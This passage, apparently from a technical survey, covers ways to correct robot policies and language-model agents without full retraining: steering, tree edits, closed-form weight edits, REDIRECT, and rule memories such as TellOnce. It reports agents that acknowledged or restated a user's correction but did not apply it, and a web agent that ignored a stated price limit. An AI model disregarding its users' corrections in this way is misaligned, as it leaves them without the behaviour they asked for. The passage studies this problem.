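where Aₜ is the speed at step t, and both t and k run from 0 to 9. Ignoring some scaling, a joint that turns at a constant speed of 0.5 gives Â₀ = 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the other nine numbers are all zero. The encoding puts the slow variations first, so the early tokens describe the general direction and the later ones add detail. When Chan and Kao inserted tokens later in the sequence instead, the robot still picked up a block but was less likely to pick the one the user had indicated.

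The number of inserted tokens determines how much control the user has. In a test with four blocks placed around a bowl, the full sequences were 8 to 36 tokens long:

| Tokens inserted | Picked up the indicated block | Straight-line distance ÷ distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

One token did little better than the 25% expected by chance. With more than two tokens, the robot took a less direct path and sometimes overshot the block, because the policy was less able to refine the motion.

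Inserting the user's tokens doesn't follow Bayes' rule, because the system uses them even if the policy would never have chosen them. This can be an advantage. When told to pick up the green cube, the policy took the wrong block every time without steering and succeeded every time with it, even though the user's tokens made up less than a quarter of the total.

Chan and Kao then had seven people steer the robot through two household tasks, after up to three practice attempts at each. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5% with steering. The second task was to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate temporarily. This takes three moves, and the policy has no memory of which ones it has already made. On its own, the robot never completed the swap and made 16.7% of the moves correctly. With a person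 keeping track of the moves and steering, it made 93.8% of them correctly.

These are large improvements, but Chan and Kao compared steering only with leaving the robot alone. They suggest that someone controlling the arm entirely with these keys would probably slam the drawer, whereas the policy closed it gently. Nobody tested this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the person could have achieved without the policy.

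### Drawing on the camera image

In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) let users steer a robot by drawing a path on the camera image, marking a target point, or giving a rough direction. They argue that choosing among the policy's own motions isn't enough, because a robot recovering from a failure may need a motion its policy can't produce. A separate, smaller model turns the user's input into a draft motion. It learned to do this from 500 recordings of the same kind of robot moving around, so it isn't tied to one task or policy.

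The system then adds noise to the draft and has the base policy denoise the result. In the basic version, the noisy chunk is

z = (1 − γ) · draft + γ · noise

γ sets the balance between the user and the policy. When γ is 0, the robot carries out the draft exactly, as with an override, and when it is 1, nothing is left of the draft and the policy acts as usual. The system raises γ with each new chunk. If γ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 each time, the robot mostly follows the user in the first chunk and has returned to its normal behaviour by the fifth. In practice, even a few denoising steps could pull the draft a long way back towards the policy's usual motion. Zou and colleagues made the change more gradual by running the denoising backwards from the draft to find the noise that would have produced it, then mixing in some random noise.

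The tests used three policies that had learned to put bread in a pot or in the left or right slot of a toaster, with the same instruction for all three targets. The robot moved in the direction the user indicated after at least 97% of interventions, but the bread didn't always end up in the right place. With π0.5, average task progress rose from 59.6% without steering to between 72.4% and 89.8%, depending on the target. With another policy, FastWAM, it rose from 46.2% to between 52.3% and 62.3%.

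After a five-minute introduction, six people who had never used the system each made five attempts at getting π0.5 to put bread in the toaster. They made about as much progress as experienced users and substantially more than the robot did alone, but they had to step in more often. Zou and colleagues explain that people who know the policy can anticipate a failure and prevent it, while newcomers tend to act after something has gone wrong. These thirty attempts suggest that the interface is easy to learn, but they covered only one task and don't show how it would work in a cluttered home.

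### Making a steer last

The robot will repeat its mistake on the next run unless the correction is stored. Steering π0.5 to the toaster's right-hand slot took an average of 2.95 interventions per attempt, so someone who wanted one slice of toast every morning would have to intervene almost 1,100 times a year.

Kwon and colleagues' stored corrections avoid some of this repetition. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses brief nudges from a person with a virtual-reality controller to adapt the policy locally, without retraining its main network. The robot then succeeded in 80% of the cases where it had previously failed, and still handled the ones it had already solved. Other methods directly calculate a small edit to the policy's parameters.

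Zou and colleagues retrain the policy on an equal mix of successful steered attempts and the original demonstrations. They leave out attempts that took too long or looked too different from an expert's. When they compared 20 attempts that passed this filter with 20 random successful ones, the filtered set produced better policies in all three tasks. Some of the random attempts taught the robot to move jerkily.

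After two or three rounds of steering and retraining, π0.5's success rate across three tasks rose by 15.5% on average, and the number of interventions per attempt dropped from 2.86 to 1.60. On the bread task, averaged over three different policies, interventions dropped from 2.60 to 0.47. The user's effort therefore improves later performance, but the policy is no longer frozen, and someone has to retrain it.

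Jiang and colleagues also retrain the policy, but they let the operator see a mistake before it happens. The operator wears a headset that overlays the robot's next 1.5 seconds of movement on the room. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes control before the robot follows it, and hands control back once the path looks right. This preview is much more specific than a policy summary because it shows what the policy is about to do in the current situation, while the operator can still prevent it.

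While the operator is in control, the policy keeps predicting what it would have done, and the system pairs each rejected prediction with what the robot did next. Suppose the operator takes over for three seconds, starting just as a prediction appears. The policy makes six predictions in that time. The operator accepts the last one by letting go, so this one correction yields five pairs.

The base policy stays fixed while the system collects these pairs. Training then uses the original demonstrations together with a penalty for each pair:

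−log σ(β(ℓ⁻ − ℓ⁺))

where ℓ⁻ and ℓ⁺ measure how poorly the policy reproduces the rejected and the corrected movement, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the penalty responds. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the policy reproduces both equally well and falls to 0.13 if ℓ⁻ is larger by 2. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to produce the corrected movement and less likely to produce the rejected one.

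Jiang and colleagues compared the new method with HG-DAgger, an established method that simply imitates the operator's corrections. Each method learned from five sessions of corrections. For a diffusion policy, the average success rate was 70.3% with the new method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a vision-language-action model, it was 76.9% with the new method and 57.8% with HG-DAgger.

That comparison changed two things at once, because the HG-DAgger operators had no preview. Further tests with the diffusion policy separated the effects. Each figure is the success rate over 25 attempts:

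| Task | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, preview | Imitation, mixed | Pairs, no preview | Pairs, preview | Pairs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |

The preview helped in every task when the policy learned from pairs, but it didn't reliably help when the policy only imitated the corrections. One likely reason is that an operator without a preview often steps in after a mistake, so the corrections include recovery movements. Policies trained on such corrections made many more recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong.

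The "mixed" columns combine two sessions with the headset preview and three without. This mix gave the best results for imitation and by far the worst for pairs. On the carrot task, the policy succeeded in one of 25 attempts before any correction and in none after learning from the mixed pairs.

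## Editing the policy directly, and where editing becomes retraining

Shields and steering work around the policy because nobody can find the parameters in a network that make an agent pick up red balls. If the policy were a short list of readable decisions, the user could find the wrong decision and change it. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019), an early method for learning policies in a readable form, is meant partly for users who want to keep tweaking a policy after training.

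### Policies a person can read

The readable form is usually a decision tree. The agent starts at the top with a yes-or-no question about its state, follows the branch for the answer, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. If the gridworld policy were a tree, one branch might go from "Is there a red ball ahead?" straight to "pick up".

The user could change that leaf to "turn left", or first add a question about whether the agent is in a corridor, which would avoid the trouble the filter caused. But after the left turn, another branch may turn the agent back, as the base policy did after the override. And the user can add the corridor question only if the agent's description of its state includes corridors.

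Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, trained trees like this to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. They wanted teammates that people could adapt. They had tried passing ingredients across a central counter with an agent from earlier work, but the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored 0. When the human player copied the agent's way of working instead, the team scored 40.

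A yes-or-no question is hard to train by gradient descent, because a small change in a parameter usually leaves the answer the same. During training, each question therefore starts out soft:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of features that describe the state, w and b are learned, and α controls how sharply y moves from 0 to 1. To choose an action, the system keeps one feature per question and rounds y to yes or no. The learning step ignores the rounding, so the gradients still carry information. Each leaf holds probabilities for actions such as "get an onion", and training penalises leaves that spread the probability over many actions.

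Larger trees learned better, so Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 256 leaves and then pruned them. The pruning program works down from the top and removes branches that no state can reach, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. For example, if one branch is followed only when the agent is holding an onion, a second check for the onion further down that branch can have only one result. After pruning, the tree for one kitchen had three leaves and the tree for the other had two, which means that its whole policy was a single check.

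In the interface, users could add or remove questions, choose which feature a question asks about, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities. The tree could grow to a depth of four, which allows 16 leaves. The state consists of 13 yes-or-no features, giving 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, though some can't occur in the game. Changing one leaf affects 4,096 of these combinations in a two-leaf tree and 512 in a full tree of depth four.

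### The Overcooked study

Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups, and everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass things to each other. In Optional Collaboration they can work alone, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points, compared with 30 for a soup with one ingredient.

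| Group | Teammate | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Tree | The participant edits the tree |
| Self-adjusting tree | The same tree | The system trains the tree for five minutes with a model of the participant, then shows the result |
| Visible tree | The same tree | The participant looks at the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same tree | A pause |
| Neural network | A network trained with 96 varied partners | A pause |

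In Optional Collaboration, participants who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved significantly between the first round and the last. The network did significantly better than the other three tree groups, but its lead over the editable trees was not significant.

Editing was less useful in Forced Coordination. The network did significantly better than all four tree groups, and no group improved significantly. The average score with editable trees dropped after the first round and then recovered. Still, several participants edited their trees well enough to beat the best network team in the third and fourth rounds.

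Participants who saw the tree did no better than those who had the same tree hidden from them. This directly tests the earlier argument that seeing a fault doesn't correct it, although a small benefit could easily go undetected with ten participants per group.

Before the study, Paleja and colleagues wrote two simple strategies by hand for Optional Collaboration. The strategy in which both cooks worked alone scored 306, and the one in which they shared ingredients scored 408. With simulated partners, the trained tree scored 171 and the network 295, both below the solo strategy. Teams with human players also scored well below 408, but that comparison is a little unfair to them because the 408 came from two programs following the same plan. Nobody tested a person alongside one of those programs.

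### What readability costs

In Forced Coordination, the tree also scored lower than the network before editing, with 315 points to 403 in simulation. Participants who edited trees therefore had to close that gap before they could get ahead.

Some of that gap may come from the training method rather than readability, because Paleja and colleagues trained the tree with one partner and the network with 96. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues train an ordinary agent first and then copy its behaviour into a compact tree program, instead of learning a tree from scratch. They report that these programs match the original agents on a range of tasks, and that people can edit the programs to correct misaligned goals in Atari games.

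How useful a readable policy is also depends on the user. Ratings of the Overcooked interface averaged 58 but ranged from below 35 to above 75. Most participants were engineering students, and those who already knew about decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), a study with 231 people, participants predicted an agent's actions better with trees than with text, but preferred to use the text.

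The largest task comes before the user is involved, when someone has to describe the world in a few meaningful features and provide actions as broad as "get an onion". A robot policy that turns camera images into joint movements has no such features or actions, and a user who already owns such a robot can't replace its network with a decision tree.

### Computing a change to the parameters

Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, edit a network directly. Theirs is one of several attempts to edit robot policies from November 2026, and *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) cites others from the same month. Abbas and Seraj worked with π0.5 in simulation, where the robot, when told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", picked up the cube but dropped it before reaching the bowl.

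To find the cause, the researchers replayed 21 recorded decisions in which the robot let go too early, changing the instruction but keeping the images and starting noise the same. Using another name for the cube made no difference. When "in the bowl" was moved next to the cube, the robot still let go in only one to three of the 21 cases. The policy had apparently connected the bowl only with the banana. With the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", the unedited robot succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, up from 3 of 32 with the original instruction.

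The edit makes the network process the original instruction roughly as it processes the better one. Mazzawi and Wunder (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, work on the theory behind such edits, starting from the finding that a prompt's influence can be expressed as a change in weights. For each of 17 layers in the part of π0.5 that reads images and text, Abbas and Seraj did the following:

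1. They recorded the layer's input under the original instruction at 72 positions in the text and images, averaged over six of the early releases. These inputs are the rows of a matrix K.
2. At each position, they took what the layer contributes under the better instruction and subtracted what it contributes under the original. These differences are the rows of V.
3. They calculated the change in weights, ΔW, that minimises

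‖KΔW − V‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term measures how far the change is from producing the wanted differences, and the second penalises large changes, with λ setting the balance. This is called a ridge objective, and its solution is a formula:

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

Suppose the only recorded input is (3, 4), and the layer's output for it should rise by 10. Ignoring λ, which is tiny, ΔW is (3, 4) × 10/25 = (1.2, 1.6), and the output rises by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. For the input (4, −3), which is at right angles to the recorded one, the change is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. But for (5, 0) the output rises by 6, although nobody recorded that input or specified a change for it. The edit affects every input that overlaps with a recorded one, in proportion to the overlap.

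### Where the edit helped

Abbas and Seraj compared the edited and unedited policies from matching starts that they hadn't used to develop the edit, except where the table says "practice":

| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube then banana | 27 of 128 | 106 of 128 | 81 | 2 |
| Pick up eyeglasses | 22 of 64 | 44 of 64 | 31 | 9 |
| Cube to the left of the bowl | 8 of 64 | 36 of 64 | 33 | 5 |
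| Cube to the right of the bowl (practice) | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Butter on the raisin box (practice) | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 0 | 4 |

A random change of the same size didn't help with the first task, so the improvement came from the content of the edit. The edited policy also still succeeded at a related task, putting only the cube in the bowl, in at least 31 of 32 attempts.

Scores did not change significantly on 13 of the 15 other tasks, including the butter task. This is only weak evidence that the edit was harmless, because a comparison with 32 pairs reliably detects only changes of about 27 percentage points or more, and three of the tasks had just 16 pairs. The simulator is also noisy. When the unedited policy repeated the butter task from the same starts, its score went from 14 to 8.

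Nobody predicted the improvements on other tasks, and nobody has tested an explanation for why the edit helped with "left" and not "right". An edit like this could just as well have harmful effects that nobody expected.

A user who can reword the instruction should probably do that instead of editing the policy. On 64 of the test starts, the unedited policy succeeded 57 times with the better wording, and the edited policy succeeded 50 times with the original wording, though the difference could be due to chance. Rewording changes only x in the formula a = g(s, πₖ(s, x)), so it doesn't affect other tasks and leaves nothing to undo. The edit is useful when the user can't control the wording, for example because another program issues the commands.

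The method also needs a wording that works, because the edit copies that wording's effect. Ten different edits failed to make the robot pick up a flat box that it had never managed to lift. In a stacking task, an edit almost eliminated one wrong decision, closing the gripper on empty air, but the robot still couldn't place the third cube reliably. Abbas and Seraj conclude that editing suits cases where the network demonstrably does the right thing under some input, and that other cases need training. The gridworld agent takes no instructions and always picks up the red ball, so it has no better input whose effect an edit could copy.

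### Training on the moment things go wrong

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REDIRECT*, deal with bad habits that a robot has picked up from its demonstrations. Their policies learned each task from 100 good episodes and 30 with a flaw, such as letting go of a cup so that it tips over. A person labels whole episodes as good or problematic, without marking where the problem starts. The system, also called REDIRECT, then works it out:

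1. In each problematic episode, it lists the moments when the robot starts moving or reverses direction.
2. For each of these moments, it finds four similar ones in good episodes, based on the robot's position, speed and, where available, camera image.
3. It measures how much the robot's next actions differ from a typical good continuation, relative to how much good episodes differ from each other.
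4. It picks the moment at which this difference rises most.

Suppose the difference at four successive moments is 0.4, 0.6, 5.1 and 5.8. The rises are 0.4, 0.2, 4.5 and 0.7, so the system picks the third moment, where the rise is largest. The difference is larger at the fourth, but by then the robot has already gone wrong. In simulation, where the true moment was known, the system's choice was within five frames of it in 74% of episodes.

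The system next copies the actions from one good episode and trains the policy to take them in the situations around that moment. Each update combines this training signal, the gradient gₑ, with one from the good episodes, gᵣ. In the simulated tasks, the system scales gₑ to 0.32 times the length of gᵣ. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

g = gᵣ + gₑ − (min(gₑ·gᵣ, 0) / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ

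For example, if gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₑ = (−0.2, 0.25), the −0.2 would partly undo what the policy learns from the good episodes. The formula removes the −0.2, so the combined update is (1, 0.25).

Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the good episodes, with the same amount of training. They also fully retrained policies on only the good episodes. ACT is another policy that produces action chunks.

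| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | REDIRECT | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated tasks, average | 68.2% | 73.7% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| Real robot, cup, π0.5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Real robot, cup, ACT | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Real robot, towel, π0.5 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

For ACT, the updates took about three minutes, compared with almost four hours for full retraining. In simulation, REDIRECT fixed 81% of the original failures and broke 5% of the original successes. When the system trained only on the replacement actions, without the good episodes, success fell to 39.0%, well below its starting rate.

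Finding the right moment mattered less than one might expect. Choosing it at random still raised average success to 81.3%, achieving more than half of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested each policy only on the task they had repaired, so we don't know how a repair would affect the other skills of a robot that has many.

Few users will have the original training episodes. The method also needs good behaviour to copy, so it wouldn't help with the red ball if every recording showed the agent picking it up.

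### Comparing the three

| | Tree edit | Closed-form edit | REDIRECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None | Six recorded decisions and a wording that works | 130 labelled episodes |
| What changes | The questions and leaves the user chooses | 13.4% of the stored values | Network parameters, over 200 to 250 updates |
| Scope | States that reach the edited part | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested |
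| How to undo it | Change the tree back | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights |
| Side effects found | Average score dipped in one kitchen | 2 of 27 successes lost on the task; no significant loss elsewhere | 5% of successes lost on the same tasks |

The amount of data doesn't clearly separate editing from retraining. The closed-form edit uses only six decisions, but it still fits parameters to recorded examples. The ridge objective has only one minimum, so gradient descent, run for long enough, would reach the same ΔW. Avoiding gradients only makes the calculation faster. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* makes the distinction even less clear, because its edit is simple arithmetic that depends on two training runs. The method fine-tunes a language model in two opposite directions, then uses the difference between the results to change the original model's weights.

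The number of changed parameters is an even worse guide. When Abbas and Seraj put a similar fix in the network's last layer, it changed only 8,056 values, but the robot closed its gripper too early and failed all 64 attempts. Their main edit changed 450 million values and succeeded in 55 of the same 64.

Reversibility doesn't do much to distinguish editing from retraining either, since anyone who keeps a copy of the old policy can undo a full retraining. Removing one correction while keeping later ones is harder, though it is easy in a tree if the later edits are on other branches. In a network, someone could subtract the correction's weight change ΔW, but the later corrections were computed for a policy that included it.

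Side effects matter most to the user, but they appear only in testing. If side effects defined the difference between editing and retraining, the same procedure would count as an edit when it went well and as retraining when it didn't.

Scope, the last criterion, is the most useful. With a small tree, a person can list the states in which the agent's choice will change before running the agent. The list shows the user where to look, though it doesn't guarantee a good result, as the filter in the corridor showed. The Super Mario patches described earlier involve training, but they also confine their changes to states that match a stated description. The closed-form edit and REDIRECT might change any behaviour, so for testing purposes they count as retraining and need the same broad checks, however small the update.

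"Without retraining" can also refer to the reward model rather than the policy. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) keeps a learned reward model fixed and lowers its reward near states that a user or a program has flagged. Before accepting a patch, the system checks whether it also lowers the reward for demonstrated behaviour that should stay the same. An agent already in use will behave as before until someone trains its policy on the new reward.

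Even the scope criterion has awkward cases. The self-adjusting tree in the Overcooked study changed through reinforcement learning, which counts as retraining by the definition used here, yet a participant could compare the old and new trees and see every difference. A tree with 256 leaves would also have an exact scope, but few people could read it. For networks, the cut-off is a matter of convention, because nothing in the procedure marks the number of updates at which repairing a policy becomes retraining it. On the cup task, REDIRECT made 250 updates to π0.5, the longer run of ordinary fine-tuning made 1,000, and full retraining made 30,000.

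## Written rules and memories for language-model agents

Abbas and Seraj's robot completed its task far more often when somebody reworded the instruction, with no change to its network. Changing the text can alter much more of the behaviour of agents built on language models, because nearly everything they do depends on text they read. For example, a program can save the sentence "remove your debug files before you finish" and add it to the text for each later task. The model then chooses its actions from a different input, with the same parameters.

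Developers call text saved for later tasks a memory, although the model itself retains nothing between tasks. A separate program stores the notes in a file or database, finds those that seem relevant to a new task, and adds them to the model's prompt. For a correction to work, the program has to store the right note and find it when it is needed, and the model has to act on it.

### When and why people step in

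Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 participants each do 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Participants could pause the agent or take over at any time. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten themselves. On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the participant took 1.6. On the tasks participants chose, the agent averaged 6.1 steps and the participant 0.9.

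People stepped in for three kinds of reason:

- The agent had made an error, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or it was stuck in a loop.
- The agent's actions didn't match what the user wanted. Sometimes it had ignored a stated limit, such as shoes "under $100". In other cases the user had never stated the preference, and thought to name a brand of toothpaste only after seeing what the agent was doing.
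- The agent needed help with something like a captcha or an awkward drop-down menu, or the user wanted to prevent a mistake that couldn't be undone.

A stored sentence suits the second kind best. It can also prevent some errors, such as filtering before searching, but it won't help an agent that can't operate the menu.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often each person stepped in, how much they did, how late in the task they did it, and whether they gave control back. They sorted the participants into four groups:

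| Pattern | How often they step in | When | Do they hand control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Rarely; they tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The clustering method returns as many groups as the researchers request, in this case four, and the sample was 20 people, so the groups are better read as convenient descriptions than as natural types. They still matter for a memory system because they determine how much it can learn. A hands-off user gives the system almost nothing to learn from, and a takeover user may finish the job without saying what was wrong.

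An agent could instead ask for input when the user is likely to want to intervene. The researchers trained a model to predict those moments, which raised its accuracy from 23.9% of steps to 85.3%. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would also score 85.3%, since people intervened at only about one step in seven, but the trained model does find some of the interventions. Sixteen people then used an agent that asked at the predicted moments, and their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than those the original 20 participants had given the earlier version. Only four people had used both versions, so part of the difference may be due to the change in raters.

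### One sentence, four rules

Whichever way the user gets a say, the result is often one short sentence typed in the middle of a task. Suppose a consultant has an agent that handles her email, and one Friday she types "do not email the client on Friday". Without the correction, the agent would send this client 3 emails every Friday, and 12 to all her clients together. Over ten Fridays, starting with this one, the sentence could mean:

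| Reading | Emails it stops |
|---|---|
| This client, this Friday | 3 |
| All clients, this Friday | 12 |
| This client, every Friday | 30 |
| All clients, every Friday | 120 |

If the client's office closes on Fridays, she meant the third reading. The first would then let through 27 emails she didn't want sent, and the fourth would hold back 90 she did want sent. She is likely to hear about the 27. The 90 are harder to notice because nobody will complain until they miss an email.

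Knowing her reason would resolve most of this ambiguity. "They're closed on Fridays" suggests she means one client and every Friday, while "I'm announcing the new prices on Monday" suggests she means this Friday and perhaps every client. Even then, it would still be unclear whether her instruction applies to a calendar invitation or a reply to an urgent question from the client, and whether a blocked email should go out on Monday or not at all.

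### Preferences inferred from edits

An experiment from 2024 put a price on getting the scope wrong. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied a writing assistant whose users say nothing about their preferences and simply edit its drafts. Their framework is called PRELUDE, and the algorithm that implements it, CIPHER, works like this:

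1. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones and retrieves the description of the user's preference stored with each.
2. A language model merges these descriptions into one and uses it to write the draft.
3. The user edits the draft. The cost is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version.
4. If the cost is above a small threshold, the model writes a new description that would explain the edits. Otherwise it stores the description it has just used.

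The assistant was GPT-4, with its weights frozen throughout. GPT-4 also simulated the user, who wanted a different style for each kind of source, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. The assistant was never told which kind of source it had.

| Method | Edit cost, 200 summaries | Edit cost, 200 emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
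| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, using the five most similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |

For the summaries, an assistant that applied a single preference to every document left the user with 20% more editing than one that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single preference commits the model to one style, which takes more work to undo where it is wrong. CIPHER's descriptions for summaries were closest to the right source's preference only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but limiting each description to similar documents was evidently enough to make them useful.

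Edits are easy to collect because users make them anyway, but they don't show the user's reasons. If the consultant deletes a client's address from a Friday draft, the program has to infer which of the four rules she was applying, or whether she was just removing a wrong address.

### The access-compliance gap

A written correction with exactly the right scope may still have no effect. *TellOnce* uses the term "access-compliance gap" for cases in which an agent's work still violates a correction that has been stored, retrieved and shown to the agent.

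To measure the gap, the researchers took 32 long transcripts of one person working with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which the agent had acted against one of the user's corrections, and turned 19 of them into test tasks with 29 preferences to check. The task descriptions left the preferences out, so the agent could learn of them only from its memory. Six models attempted the tasks, with the following average results:

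| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with criteria and checks during the work | 70.1% |

Mem0's violations may come from failing to retrieve the right note as well as from failing to follow it. The fourth row rules out retrieval failure because the agents were shown every rule, yet they still violated 45% of the preferences. Agents often acknowledged a correction, or even repeated the rule in their plans, but did not apply it in the finished work. Sometimes they treated the preference as less important than completing the task.

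The exact percentages are specific to one user's habits. The researchers also chose preferences that had repeatedly caused friction, which are presumably the hardest for agents to follow, so agents may follow typical instructions more often.

### From a correction to a check

TellOnce, the system, tries to close the gap by turning a correction into a rule and, where possible, attaching a test of whether the agent followed it:

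1. A language model reads the user's latest message and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. If in doubt, it assumes so.
2. The model then reads the recent conversation to find out what the message refers to. It notes what the user rejected and what was still acceptable, with exact quotations from the user as support.
3. It compares the correction with the stored rules and keeps, revises, replaces, splits or adds one. It may remove a requirement only if the user has explicitly withdrawn it. If the meaning or scope is unclear, it searches the session for up to five relevant excerpts and tries once more. If that fails, it stores nothing.
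4. It decides how to check the rule. An ordinary program can check a word limit. A rule that takes judgement goes to a language model with written criteria. If neither kind of check is reliable, the rule remains as advice to the agent.
5. Before using a check, the system tries it on three to nine invented cases. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and every label and every result has to agree.
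6. In later tasks, the system shows the agent the rules that apply. It runs the checks before an action, after the agent has produced a file, or before the reply goes out. A failed check can block the action or send the work back, up to three times for each message from the user.

The consultant's sentence would probably not get past the third step, because it doesn't specify which client or which Fridays. The procedure has no step for asking her, so she could easily believe she had corrected the agent when she hadn't. "From now on, never email Harlow on Fridays" would be clear enough to store. Checking it would require a language model, because TellOnce uses ordinary programs only for rules that have no conditions or exceptions. The check would also have to run before the agent sends the email, since afterwards it could only report the mistake.

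The researchers tested the early steps on 192 instructions whose correct handling was known. The system stored none of the 72 that were temporary or unclear. It accepted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last, and captured the full meaning of 105. Checks were harder to produce. Of 31 correctly written rules, 19 could not be judged from what the system could observe, and it rightly made no check for them. Only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed all its trial cases, so about three quarters of the 31 rules would have remained plain text.

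### How much the checks add

The main experiments used two benchmarks. In ClawArena, an agent answers a series of questions about a workspace whose files change as it works. In the part of MemoryArena used here, the agent plans trips for groups of travellers. A language model with a hidden list of preferences played the user and corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections.

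The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the agent violated at least one preference, averaged over three simulated users. PGMem is the memory system that came closest to TellOnce. "Text only" means that the agent saw the relevant TellOnce rules but no checks were run.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce, text only | TellOnce, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
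| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the lowest rate in all six rows, but most of the improvement came from well-written rules rather than the checks. For GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, the rules alone lowered the rate by 50.0 points, and the checks lowered it by another 15.1. On MemoryArena, the checks lowered it by at most 2.7 points. The checks helped most where agents were still ignoring many of the rules they had read. This fits the idea of an access-compliance gap, but also shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

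The violation rate is strict, since an agent that follows nine out of ten preferences on a question counts the same as one that follows none. With everything switched on, the agents still violated at least one preference on more than a third of the ClawArena questions.

Following the user's preferences had little effect on how well the agents did their tasks. TellOnce's task scores were never more than about 1.6 points below the best alternative. In SWE-Together, a separate test on coding tasks, the feedback was about doing the work properly rather than personal taste. After learning from 60 tasks, agents scored slightly higher on the first version of their work for 49 new tasks, with 38.2 instead of 36.4 for Luna and 38.6 instead of 37.0 for Sol. By the end of the conversation, the gain had shrunk to 0.6 points for Luna and grown to 5.4 for Sol.

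How far these results carry over to people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. *TellOnce* compared the simulation with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The simulation spotted 95% of the moments when the researcher had corrected the agent, and stayed silent at 94% of the rest. But its feedback matched the researcher's complaint only 67% of the time. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, which is the easiest case for a system that stores rules.

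Another problem with the set-up is that one model, GPT-6 Luna, played the user, wrote the rules, checked the drafts and judged the violations. If it consistently misreads a preference, a draft revised to pass the check will also be judged compliant, although a person might disagree. The other memory systems used the same model, but they didn't get its verdicts to use when revising their drafts.

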